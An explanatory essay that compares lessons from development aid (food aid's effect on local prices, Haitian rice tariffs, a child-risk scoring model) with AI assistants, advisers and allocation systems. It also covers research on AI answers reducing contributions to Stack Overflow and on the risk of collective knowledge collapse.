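# What failures in development aid teach about AI systems that help people at scale

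## Why aid agencies and AI systems can be compared

Development aid is the money, goods and advice that governments, international bodies and charities supply to people in poorer countries. The people who fund and design it are not the people who receive it. A taxpayer in Norway helps fund a clinic in Malawi without visiting it, an official in a capital city decides what the clinic will stock, and the patient can get only what is there. If the clinic is useless to the patient, neither the taxpayer nor the official loses anything, and they may never find out.

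Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, give advice and rank applicants for large numbers of people, many of whom neither pay for the systems nor have a say in their design. Aid agencies have served people in the same position for decades and have a long record of failed projects. Since about 2020, several writers have asked how far the lessons of those failures apply to AI.

### Terms

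The *helper* designs and delivers the help, the *funder* pays for it and can end it by stopping payment, and the *recipient* is the person who should benefit. When a charity hands out mosquito nets against malaria, the charity is the helper, the foreign ministry that pays for the nets through a grant is the funder, and a family that sleeps under a net is the recipient. In AI, the helper may be a developer such as OpenAI, or a hospital that sets up a chatbot for its patients. The funder may be a group of investors, a foundation, or users who subscribe.

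A net is an *in-kind transfer*, which means help given as goods or services. A *cash transfer* would give the family the price of the net, which they could spend on a net or on something they need more.

The nets that the charity delivers are its *output*. The *outcome* is what changes in the family's life, in this case fewer bouts of malaria. Outcomes are slow and expensive to measure, so helpers often track a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about, such as the share of homes where a surveyor finds a net hanging. (A net can hang over an empty bed.)

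A *feedback loop* lets recipients' experience change what the helper does next. For example, families complain that their bed nets tear, and the charity orders stronger ones. A *randomised trial* assigns people or places to a treatment by chance, so that any gap in results is due to the treatment rather than to earlier differences between the groups. The charity might draw lots to decide which 100 of 200 villages get nets this year, then compare malaria cases in the two groups.

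### Three kinds of AI help

AI systems help people in three ways, which differ above all in who picks the system.

An *assistant* is a system that a person opens and puts questions to. The best known is ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use it each week. Users choose their assistant and can switch to a rival, unlike a villager served by the only relief agency in the district. Users on the free plan are still recipients in one respect, because someone else pays for the service.

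Use of generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, is growing almost everywhere, but unevenly. Microsoft estimates each quarter what share of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide have used a generative AI product. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put the share for the first quarter at 27.5% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. By the second quarter the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%, and 18.8% worldwide, according to a Chinese technology site's summary of the next edition, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap therefore widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although each region's share grew by about 5% relative to its starting level. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, in Asia and in countries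 with low scores on the UN's human development index. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

An *adviser* is a system that an organisation gives to its clients or staff to use. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers eight AI deployments in seven countries, all free to the user and run by non-profits. The one with the most users, a health service called PROMPTS, handles about 1.1 million text messages a month and reaches some 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. FarmerChat serves about 15,000 farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and ASHABot serves about 5,000 health workers in India. In these cases the organisation chose the system. A woman can ignore a text from PROMPTS, but she did not pick the service from among competitors.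 The research also leans towards the helpers' side, since the interviews were with ten AI developers and seven experts who worked on the projects, and with none of the women, farmers or patients.

An *allocation system* decides, or helps an official decide, who receives something. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes one that scores 3.9 million children for risk in an unnamed South American country. Every month it generates lists that local childhood offices in pilot areas use to decide which children to look at first. Families did not choose this system and may never learn that a model ranked their children.

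### Writers who have compared aid with AI

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) made this comparison in *Decolonial AI*, before chat assistants were widely used. Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The three argue that AI reproduces coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, in five areas, including international development. They attribute the failure of development projects to paternalism, technological solutionism (treating a social problem as a technical one) and predatory inclusion, which brings poor people into a system on terms that exploit them. They propose co-development as one remedy, in which a community and engineers design the system together.

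They also object to companies that try out unfinished systems in countries with weak regulation. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that developed its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, intending to sell them for use in American and British ones. The Nigerian case fits that account better, since the Kenyan vote came nine months after the 2016 American election. The paper argues from history and theory. It does not compare projects with and without paternalist helpers, so its diagnosis of why aid fails is a hypothesis, though a plausible one.

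*From Aid to AI'd* (2025), by the British development consultancy the Springfield Centre, responds to a Financial Times article that proposed AI would replace foreign aid. The article appeared after the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and European governments began cutting their own aid budgets. The paper describes AI as the latest in a line of "silver bullets" that includes microfinance, mobile money and blockchain. A diagnostic tool does little for a clinic without electricity, transport or staff who can interpret the result, and an AI tutor does little for a child who is hungry or absent. The paper therefore calls AI "a multiplier not a substitute" and argues that funders should examine infrastructure, incentives and institutions before choosing a technology.

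This opinion piece is short and has no data, and its list of disappointments is harsher than the record justifies. Morgan Fairless, who also sees AI as one of a series of fashions in development, points out that the mobile money service M-Pesa greatly widened access to finance in Kenya after the British aid ministry put in £1 million and Vodafone matched it. One Laptop per Child, which gave cheap computers to schoolchildren, supports the argument better. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues report that many of the laptops went unused or were used for games because teachers had no training, nobody had adapted the curriculum, and schools lacked power and internet access.

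Some early evidence on AI itself comes from a survey, cited by Fairless, of charities' community health worker programmes. About 60% used an AI tool, but only one of 28 programmes reported meaningful integration with the public health system. Two-thirds of the charities said the systems they worked in were not ready for AI. An update covering 44 programmes found only a few under rigorous evaluation, so the effect of most of these tools on patients is still unknown. The survey is therefore better evidence that charities adopted AI hastily than that the tools failed.

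Galdon Clavell and Magaard come closest to measuring the problem. They write for the foundation of Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and draw mostly on its work. The hardest constraint they meet in the Global South is state capacity. In their example, a landslide model helps only to the extent that the state can get a warning from a dashboard to a village and then evacuate people. Yet they say the lack of audits is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". The two claims are compatible because the first is about the capacity to act on a system's results, while the second is about the capacity to audit the system, which they think would grow with funding.

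Their count supports the second claim. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, while Eticas found fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. About a dozen institutions supply most of the dedicated money for AI in development, an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year, and as far as the two authors know, none of them makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. An audit organisation has an interest in recommending such a condition, but that does not change the count.

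Some AI systems that help people at scale are already part of aid programmes, which aid funders and AI companies run together. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership of grants, usage credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility, largely in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but worry that a generation of services will depend on one commercial model, with benchmarks from the company that sells it.

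The Frontier Tech Hub, a programme of Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), has tested new technologies in poor countries for nearly a decade. FCDO's *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development* is more hopeful than the sceptics' accounts. It agrees that "the breakthrough was rarely the algorithm", but concludes that helpers can arrange the surrounding conditions if they plan for them. For example, the designers of Brazil's ALICE, which looks for corruption in public purchasing, limited the number of cases it flags to what human auditors could realistically follow up.

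The Hub openly describes waste in its own sector. In 2008 Uganda had more than 80 mobile health applications on trial. None reached national scale or shared data with another, and by 2012 the government had halted new pilots until common standards existed. The Hub's answer is to share code, tools and lessons so that each team can build on earlier work. It offers less evidence for the benefits of sharing than for the waste. A tool that searches past evaluations found lessons from earlier Ebola programmes in two days instead of several weeks, but the Hub gives no figure for what effect the faster search had in an outbreak.

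### Five questions for each case

All four accounts deal mainly with AI that an agency, a company or a government brings to people. They are of little use for understanding an assistant that a billion people choose to use, which is less like aid because its users can leave. Five questions apply to aid projects and to all three kinds of AI help. The child-risk model that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe illustrates what each question can reveal.

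1. **Who decided?** An international institution funded the model, an academic centre on another continent helped to develop it, and officials in the country put it to use. The families it scores appear nowhere in that chain.

2. **What could they see?** The model combines 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Many migrant children have no national identity number and so probably leave few traces there. The model rated children with citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, although the auditors thought migrant children the likelier group to be in danger.

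3. **What did they measure?** Officials presented the score as a child's risk of harm. The model in fact predicts entry into a programme that separates children from their families, a proxy that the developers picked because it was the easiest of five candidates to predict. Many abused children never enter that programme. The advertised accuracy figure was 0.94, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who entered the programme above a randomly chosen child who did not. At the threshold that triggers an alert, the model caught 73% of the children who entered.

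4. **Who bore the errors?** Roughly one in four of the children whom the state did separate had scored as not at risk, and a caseworker who trusted the 0.94 would have had little reason to look at them. False alarms fell on families too. Alerts go to about the top 5% of scores, or 50 children in every 1,000, while only about 3 in 1,000 enter the programme. For the other families an alert may bring useful support or an unwelcome inspection.

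5. **How did correction arrive?** The institution that had funded the model prompted an audit, which Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020. Eticas delivered its report, with a full set of proposed repairs, in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned the report never published it, and Eticas does not know whether they adopted any of the repairs. It assumes that the model is still scoring children.

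## Food aid and local grain prices

Food aid is grain or other food that richer countries give to poorer ones or sell to them on easy terms. The United States has sent it abroad since 1954 under Public Law 480, at first largely to dispose of surplus harvests. Hungry people who receive the food benefit, but critics have long worried that it hurts farmers who sell grain in the same markets. People now have a similar worry that free AI answers will discourage people from writing for public websites.

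### Schultz's argument and Fisher's reply

The economist Theodore Schultz warned in 1960 that food aid could discourage local farming. Families who receive free grain buy less at the market, and some sell part of their ration, so sellers have to accept a lower price. Farmers then earn less from the harvest and have less reason to plant a large crop the next year. The resulting fall in local production is called the *disincentive effect*, and it may leave the country needing more food from abroad.

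Franklin Fisher replied in 1963 that free food is also income. A family that receives a sack of wheat keeps the money it would have paid for one and spends some of it on food, which pushes the price back up. Mohapatra, Barrett and colleagues (1999), in *Does Food Aid Really Discourage Food Production?*, added another effect that favours farmers. A country that receives free wheat spends less foreign currency on wheat imports, so its own currency may strengthen, which makes imported fertiliser cheaper for its farmers. In their model of a farming household, aid can raise or lower food production, so the question can only be settled with data.

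The extra demand that Fisher described rarely cancels the whole fall in price. To do so, a gift of grain would have to raise demand for grain by as much as the gift itself, and people spend only part of any extra income on food. Barrett (2006), in *Food Aid's Intended and Unintended Consequences*, therefore expects food aid in kind to add more to supply than to demand. The harm can still be slight. Seevers (1968), in *An Evaluation of the Disincentive Effect Caused by P. L. 480 Shipments*, estimated that sending India 20% more grain between 1956–57 and 1961–62 would have lowered grain prices there by 1.6% and Indian output by 0.4%.

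### A worked example

In a hypothetical isolated village with a single grain market, residents want to buy 120 − 10P units at a price of P, and local farmers want to sell 20 + 10P. The two amounts are equal when P is 5, and the farmers then sell 70 units.

A charity now gives the residents cash, so they want to buy 4 more units at any given price. Demand becomes 124 − 10P, the price rises to 5.2, and the farmers sell 72 units.

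Suppose the charity instead trucks in 20 units of free grain, which raises demand by the same 4 units. Total supply is now 40 + 10P. The price falls to 4.2 and the farmers sell only 62 units.

| Situation | Price | Local farmers' sales | Farmers' takings | Grain residents eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.0 | 70 | 350 | 70 |
| Cash | 5.2 | 72 | 374 | 72 |
| Free grain, isolated village | 4.2 | 62 | 260 | 82 |
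| Free grain, well-connected village | 5.0 | 70 | 350 | 74 |

In the isolated village, residents eat 12 units more than they did without the gift. The other 8 units of the gift replace grain that local farmers would have sold, and the farmers' revenue falls by about a quarter. A family that grows no grain benefits even if it receives none of the gift, because its food is now cheaper.

The last row of the table assumes a good road to a city where grain always sells for 5, so no trader will accept 4.2 in the village. At a price of 5, residents want 74 units, while the farmers and the charity together supply 90, so traders take the other 16 to the city. The village is too small to affect the city's price, so its farmers sell as much as before. Transport costs bring back part of the problem. If moving a unit costs 0.5, the village price can fall to 4.5 before traders gain by taking grain to the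 city, and the farmers then sell 65 units.

### Food boxes and cash in Mexico

The best test of this reasoning comes from an experiment that Mexico's government designed to learn how aid changed what people ate. In late 2003 the government began a food programme for very poor villages, the Programa de Apoyo Alimentario, and picked 208 villages at random for the experiment. Half received monthly boxes of food, a quarter received cash and a quarter received nothing. Surveyors also recorded prices in the village shops, and Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) analysed those prices for 194 of the villages in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*.

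About 89% of households qualified for help. The box held rice, beans, corn flour, oil, powdered milk and other packaged food worth 206 pesos in local shops, or about $20. The cash payment was 150 pesos. Families would not have bought everything in the box, and the researchers estimate that it was worth about 146 pesos to them. Because the two kinds of help raised incomes by similar amounts, a difference in prices would mostly reflect the extra food supplied.

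Prices of the foods in the box were 3.9% lower in villages that got food than in those that got cash. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 times in 100. Prices were also 3.7% lower than in villages that got nothing, although the evidence for that gap is weaker. Cash had no detectable effect on prices. The gap between food and cash villages showed no sign of fading over the period covered, 8 to 22 months after deliveries began.

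A 4% fall in price is small compared with the amount of food that arrived. The boxes supplied 29% of the beans and about 100% of the corn flour that the villages would normally have eaten. In the imaginary isolated village, a gift equal to 29% of normal sales cut the price by 16%. Mexican shopkeepers buy their stock from outside the village and can order less, which probably explains most of the difference.

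The effect was clearest in remote places, as the example predicts. Cunha and colleagues split the villages in half by income, population and distance from larger towns. In the less developed half, prices were 5.3% lower with food than with cash. In the other half they were 2.5% lower, but that gap and the difference between the halves could both be due to chance. The contrast was sharper when villages were grouped by their links to outside markets. Food lowered prices by 6.3% relative to cash where local prices had little connection to those in Mexico City, and by 0.6% elsewhere. The gap also varied with competition. It was 5.5% where shops appeared able to set high prices and zero where they did not, so some of the buyers' gain probably came from shopkeepers' profit margins.

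For a household in the less developed villages that only buys food, the researchers value the lower prices at 28 pesos a month, or 14% of the value of the aid. This estimate is very uncertain, since chance alone would produce a figure at least that far from zero about half the time. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, puts the gain at over 40%, but it relies on a 2013 draft of the research.

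The experiment gives less information about the people who lost. Villagers did not make the packaged foods, so shopkeepers probably bore most of the losses, but the survey could not identify them. Farmers could also lose, because their crops compete with the food in the boxes. Their yearly profits were 42 pesos lower with food than with cash, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average profits in both groups were higher than in the villages that got nothing. Farmers in the cash villages also spent about 211 pesos more on production, which fits the idea that higher prices encourage planting, though the evidence is again weak. The food boxes may have helped farmers less than cash did, but these results do not suggest that they left farmers worse off than no aid.

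### Food aid in Ethiopia

Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, food production per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell steeply while food aid to the region rose almost fivefold. Agencies send food to places where harvests fail, so aid would rise as production fell even if the aid did farmers no harm. Some observers nonetheless concluded that the aid had caused the decline.

Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005), in *Does food aid really have disincentive effects?*, tried to separate these explanations using household surveys from Ethiopia, Africa's largest recipient of food aid. A simple comparison of households with and without aid suggested that it strongly discouraged work and investment in the farm. But agencies often choose households that are already in difficulty. A disabled farmer, for example, may both receive free grain and work few hours because of the disability. When the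 researchers controlled for land, household size, location, and the age, sex and education of the head of the household, the apparent disincentives vanished. In national figures from across Africa, aid may even have raised food production slightly in the short term.

Aid can raise production if it relieves a shortage of money at the right moment. Barrett describes a project in Kenya's Baringo district that gave people food in exchange for work during the lean season. Small farmers who took part were able to buy fertiliser and hire workers for their own fields.

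The household results are good evidence against the claim that food aid makes recipients lazy. They are weaker evidence against Schultz, who was concerned with everyone who sells grain, including farmers who get no aid. Abdulai and colleagues acknowledge that badly targeted aid could still hurt those farmers by lowering prices, but they think the national figures suggest that the effect is generally not large.

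Studies of prices address Schultz's argument more directly, but their findings conflict. Tadesse and Shively (2009), in *Food aid, food prices and producer disincentives in Ethiopia*, examined monthly prices of three commodities in three markets from 1996 to 2006. Prices were lower the year after larger food aid shipments, though apparently only for commodities that are also traded internationally. Shipments below about 10% of domestic production seemed harmless, while larger ones showed signs of disrupting local markets.

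In *Food aid, cash transfers and producer prices in Ethiopia*, Arega and Shively (2019) found much less harm, although food aid in 2009 reached 18% of the production of the three grains they studied. They used monthly prices from 37 zones between 2007 and 2010. At first, emergency food aid appeared to lower the prices of wheat, maize and teff, a staple grain in Ethiopia, but most of that link disappeared once they controlled for rainfall, harvests, the season and the general price trend. Teff still became slightly cheaper in the month after emergency deliveries, while maize became more expensive in the month they arrived.

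Shively worked on both studies, and the later one offers an explanation for their different results. In 2005 Ethiopia started the Productive Safety Net Programme, which delivered food and cash on a more predictable schedule. Communities helped choose the recipients, and the programme scheduled its public works outside the main farming season. These improvements may well have reduced the damage done by aid, but the difference may also reflect better data, since the earlier study had to estimate monthly aid from annual shipments. The 10% threshold is therefore a finding about three Ethiopian markets in one decade, and planners elsewhere should not treat it as a safe limit.

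Barrett's review covers a wider set of cases and concludes that food aid is most likely to do harm when it arrives at the wrong time, goes to people who are not short of food, or enters a market poorly connected to others. Sorghum prices collapsed in southern Somalia in 2000 partly because aid for Ethiopia arrived late and crossed the border as Somali farmers were harvesting. Liberian refugees in Sierra Leone also lowered local prices in 1990 and 1991 by selling some of their rations, but they did so in the hungry season, when many of their neighbours needed cheaper food.

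Barrett finds no evidence that food aid does lasting damage to national production, but calls the research thin and often contradictory. He also co-authored the 1999 model and the household study in Ethiopia, so these three sceptical accounts are not independent of each other. Arega and Shively's work gives his view some independent support.

### Haitian rice

In 2010 Bill Clinton, the former American president, apologised to a Senate committee for making Haiti cut its tariffs on American rice. "It was a mistake that I was a party to," he said, in a statement reproduced in Democracy Now!'s *We Made a Devil's Bargain*. The programme's presenter said the policy "wiped out Haitian rice farming".

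Production figures do not support that last claim. Cochrane, Childs and Rosen describe two policy changes in *Haiti's U.S. Rice Imports* (2016). In 1986 Haiti lifted its limits on the quantity of rice imports and set a 50% tariff. Imports rose from 7,000 tonnes in 1985 to 25,000 in 1986 and more than 140,000 in 1994. In 1995 the government cut the tariff to 3%, and imports jumped to 207,000 tonnes. About two-thirds of the increase from 1985 to 1995 therefore came before the tariff cut for which Clinton apologised.

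Haitian farmers meanwhile kept growing roughly the same amount of rice. From 2005/06 they harvested an average of 114,400 tonnes of unmilled rice a year, almost the same as in the previous decade and about 10,000 tonnes below the 1980s average. Imports mostly met new demand for rice. The rice supply per person rose from 13 kilograms in 1985 to 48 in 2011, and total calories per person rose by 11%. By then imports made up at least 80% of the rice that Haitians ate.

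Farmers can lose a great deal without producing less. Josling (2017), in *Three Interventions in the Rice Market in Haiti*, says that the prices farmers received fell significantly after the 1995 tariff cut and that they were poorly placed to adjust. (Josling puts the earlier tariff at 35% rather than 50%.) A farmer interviewed by Biggs and O'Connor in *How efforts to send Haiti cheap rice made it hard for the nation to produce its own* said, "Miami rice has lowered our prices". Output may have held up because rice growers had few other ways to earn a living.

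It is harder to know whether production would have grown if Haiti had kept its barriers. Rice yields more than doubled between 1960 and the mid-1980s and then stopped rising. Cochrane and colleagues attribute the later decline to neglected irrigation canals, worsening soil and farmers' lack of access to seed and fertiliser. Haitian farmers averaged 1.83 tonnes per hectare after 2005, compared with 4.85 in the neighbouring Dominican Republic. A Taiwanese-backed project raised yields to 3.5 tonnes for 4,000 Haitian farmers, which suggests that much of the problem can be fixed.

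Josling sees no change in the production trend in the mid-1990s, which counts against the 1995 tariff cut as the main cause of stagnation. But yields stopped rising around 1986, when Haiti first opened its market. These figures cannot rule out the possibility that cheap imports made farmers and officials less willing to pay for canals and fertiliser. Production has since fallen further. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2024) estimated the 2023/24 crop at 55,000 tonnes of milled rice, 19% below the five-year average. That drop came so long after the tariff cut that it probably has more recent causes.

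Trade policy explains most of the import surge, since imports jumped when Haiti lifted its limits on them and again when it cut the tariff. Cochrane and colleagues report that almost all American rice sales to Haiti are commercial, but they describe recent trade, and free or subsidised rice may have mattered more in the 1990s. In *Haiti Rice Value Chain Assessment*, a study for the charity Oxfam America, Wilcock and Jean-Pierre (2012) blame food aid, commercial imports and Haiti's incoherent farm and trade policies. Dividing the blame into percentages would require knowing how much of the rice imported in the 1990s was aid.

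Aid donors still played a large part, because the tariff cut belonged to a package of economic reforms that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank proposed with American support. Haiti is therefore an example of outside helpers promoting a policy that hurt people who had little say in it, rather than a good example of free grain ruining farmers.

Restoring the tariff would move the cost to other poor people. Josling estimates that a 20% tariff would bring rice farmers about $32 million in its first year and cost consumers $124 million, though the government would collect much of that as revenue. A 50% subsidy on fertiliser looks better, with benefits worth at least 3.6 times its cost. The gains would end with the subsidy unless Haiti also made longer-term improvements to its farms.

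### Buying locally, timing, targeting and cash

Helpers can avoid shipping grain across an ocean by buying it near the people who need it, but the effect on prices depends on where they buy. If the charity in the worked example bought its 20 units in the same village where it gave them away, the purchase would offset the added grain, and the price would be 5.2, as it was with cash. If it instead bought them in a second isolated village with the same demand and supply as the first had before any help, the price there would rise from 5 to 6. Farmers in the second village would gain, but residents would eat 60 units instead of 70. The price in the village that received the grain would still fall to 4.2, so buying in the region would not protect farmers who sell near the distribution point.

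In 2006, Barrett found very little careful research on local purchases, but many stories of traders who held back grain because they expected an agency to buy it. Arega and Shively cite a later study of seven countries (Garg and colleagues, 2013) that found no significant link between the local purchase and distribution of food aid and the level or volatility of prices. The projects in that study were small and short, so modest purchases look reasonably safe, but large ones could still be risky in a bad year. Ethiopia's government stopped donors from buying grain locally when prices soared between 2007 and 2010.

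The argument for timing food aid well is sensible and backed by several case histories, but it has less statistical support. Arega and Shively checked whether the effect of aid on prices varied with the season or the size of the harvest, and found no strong sign that it did. Ethiopia's programme may already have timed its deliveries well, which would leave few badly timed ones to compare. Tadesse and Shively propose sending less food to places with good harvests, but they tested the idea only in a simulation.

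Targeting matters because food aid takes few sales from farmers when it goes to families too poor to buy much grain, but better-off families who receive it will buy less. Some programmes try to reach the poorest by offering food in exchange for work at low pay, expecting that only people with no better option will accept. Barrett reports that this failed in parts of rural Ethiopia, where richer households had workers to spare and took the jobs, while the poorest households had too few able adults to take part.

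Cash has the strongest evidence for protecting local sellers, from the Mexican experiment, and it lets recipients decide what to buy. It works best where traders can bring in more food. In Ethiopia, Arega and Shively found that cash payments were associated with somewhat higher grain prices, most clearly for teff. Higher prices hurt poor families who buy food but receive no cash. Arega and Shively also cite Sabates-Wheeler and Devereux (2010), who found that food, alone or with cash, did more than cash alone for Ethiopian households' income growth, livestock and food security. Food may therefore be the better choice where the market is isolated and the harvest has failed.

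Since 1977, the United States has required charities and other agencies that want to sell American food aid in a recipient country to show first that the sales will not substantially discourage local farming. Barrett considers many of these assessments good, but calls others "superficial and somewhat self-serving". Many American charities relied on food aid to help pay for their staff and field offices, so they had a financial reason to conclude that the next shipment would do no damage.

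## Free AI answers and contributions to shared knowledge

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions without pay. Anyone can read the answers, so a solution that one person posts can save thousands of others the same work. AI companies trained chatbots on those answers, and many programmers now ask a chatbot instead. Free AI answers could discourage people from writing for the public archive, just as free grain can discourage farmers from growing their own.

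### The knowledge-collapse model

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the MIT researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model mathematically how this could happen. They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everybody, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. The two are complements: each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself, just as a list of symptoms doesn't help a doctor who does not understand the disease.

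People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the theory, gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer mainly wants a working program. A public note about the solution would help many others but bring the engineer little, so the benefit to others doesn't affect how hard the engineer works.

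Let X stand for the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the facts that matter to everyone. Let Y stand for how precisely one person knows their own situation. The person's expected payoff is

payoff = a·G(X) + b·G(X)·G(Y) − cost of effort

where a and b are fixed weights and G is the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful. Multiplying G(X) by G(Y) makes the two kinds of knowledge complements, since the product is small if either one is small. Effort and AI advice both enter through Y:

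Y = what the person already knew + k × effort + accuracy of AI advice

where k is a fixed rate. G rises more and more slowly as Y grows. Better advice therefore reduces what an extra hour of study adds, and people study less. At first they are better off, because they make good decisions with less work.

The trouble comes from the shared stock, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

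1/(next X) = 1/(X + λE) + d

Here E is the community's total effort, λ is the rate at which effort adds to general knowledge, and d measures how fast change in the world makes old knowledge obsolete. If d is 0.1 and X is 5, effort must add 5 units every period to keep X at 5. If AI advice cuts that contribution to 2 units, X falls to 4.1 after one period and eventually settles near 3.6. In the full model it would fall further, because people have less reason to study their own situation when general knowledge is poor.

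Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, the stock can disappear completely. An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. The threshold is 4 because, when X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to X squared, while the effort that people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. Above an elasticity of 4, that power is greater than 2, so people put in too little effort to maintain the stock.

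Even then, a community can keep most of its general knowledge if it starts with enough and the AI's accuracy is below a critical level. A community that starts with too little loses all of it, and more accurate AI raises the amount needed at the start. Above the critical level, every community loses all its general knowledge. If the elasticity is below 4, this total loss does not happen, but more accurate AI still leaves a community with less general knowledge.

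More accurate advice can therefore make people worse off in the long run. Once advice is good, improving it changes few decisions, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it remains. As long as people start with a modest idea of their own situation, welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could suspend AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then cap the advice's accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare. The regulator would have little room for error. In a very large community with an elasticity above 4, their formulas put that level at more than 80% of the accuracy at which general knowledge collapses.

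In the model, better pooling of human knowledge, for example through public forums and open archives, always helps. The same effort then adds more to the shared stock, and a larger stock gives everyone more reason to learn. Pooling has no offsetting harm, because it does not replace anyone's effort. But its protection grows slowly, because the critical accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. A community must therefore keep multiplying in size to withstand steady improvements in AI.

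*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In the paper's model, each person gains by using AI, but developers retrain AI systems on the systems' own output, which makes the systems worse and can leave everyone worse off.

### Objections to the model

Everyone in the model lives for one period, has the same abilities and studies only for private benefit. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include older experts who teach because they care about younger people or about their own reputation. AI advice does not remove those motives. If such experts add even a little general knowledge each period, regardless of what learners do, the stock of that knowledge can no longer fall to zero.

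Acemoglu and colleagues had already found the same for the case where AI itself adds a fixed amount of new knowledge. They consider this realistic in areas such as formal proof, where a computer can check the result. Their calculation also weakens Robbins's objection. A fixed contribution keeps the stock of knowledge above some minimum, but that minimum may be low, and more accurate AI still reduces the stock.

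Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, go further and argue that AI's contribution could grow as its advice improves. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and makes biological knowledge available to researchers everywhere. AI could also make it easier for people to share what they learn, for instance by helping a programmer turn a one-off fix into documentation. If these gains outweigh the lost human effort, general knowledge grows as AI becomes more accurate. This is the strongest objection to the theory, because AI developers are improving the same systems for research and for everyday advice. It is weaker in fields where nobody can quickly check whether an AI's new idea is right.

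They also stress that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably varies a lot, since doctors and engineers must keep up their training to hold a licence and avoid lawsuits, while a hobbyist can stop. The proposed cap on accuracy seems impractical to them because no company wants to make its own product worse. Their reminder that Socrates made similar complaints about writing is less persuasive, because they accept that writing stored people's reasoning whereas AI can replace it.

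### Stack Overflow and Reddit

OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on a single day, 30 November 2022, without the kind of lottery that Mexico's government used to decide which villages received food. Researchers have therefore had to look for comparison groups. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer the chatbot, and two covered advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

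Six months after the release, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer questions and answers than would be expected from activity on the comparison sites. Weekly posts had taken six years to fall from about 110,000 in 2016 to around 60,000, then fell to around 40,000 in those six months. Readers rated the remaining posts about as highly as before, and experts as well as beginners posted less, so the missing posts were not just bad ones.

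The decline has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, new questions were about 80% below the pre-ChatGPT trend. Questions declined for all 30 languages, and tended to decline fastest for those with the most questions before ChatGPT, such as Python. Chatbots probably had more material to learn from in those languages.

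The questions that remain are harder. Han and colleagues used a language model to grade a sample of 54,600 Python questions. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that AI wears away easy knowledge first, while complex knowledge persists. But these are shares of a much smaller total. If the number of Python questions also fell by 80%, basic questions fell by more than 95% and advanced ones by roughly a fifth or more.

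ChatGPT may not be responsible for the whole 80%. Han and colleagues had no comparison sites for that figure, so it also includes the effects of a 2023 strike by the site's volunteer moderators and any other changes since 2022. The earlier 25% estimate is smaller but gives better evidence that ChatGPT was the cause.

The people who used to supply most of the answers have also become less active. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and after ChatGPT's release. Habitual answerers, who each averaged nearly 4 answers a week at the start of the study, immediately began posting about 0.2 fewer. Habitual askers posted more answers on average, but these resembled ChatGPT's more closely than before, and the people who had asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them. The higher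 average also overstates how much habitual askers made up for the decline. About 7,300 of them answered at least one question in the year before the release, but only 3,400 did so in the year after. Many of those who stopped had seldom answered, so their departure raised the average.

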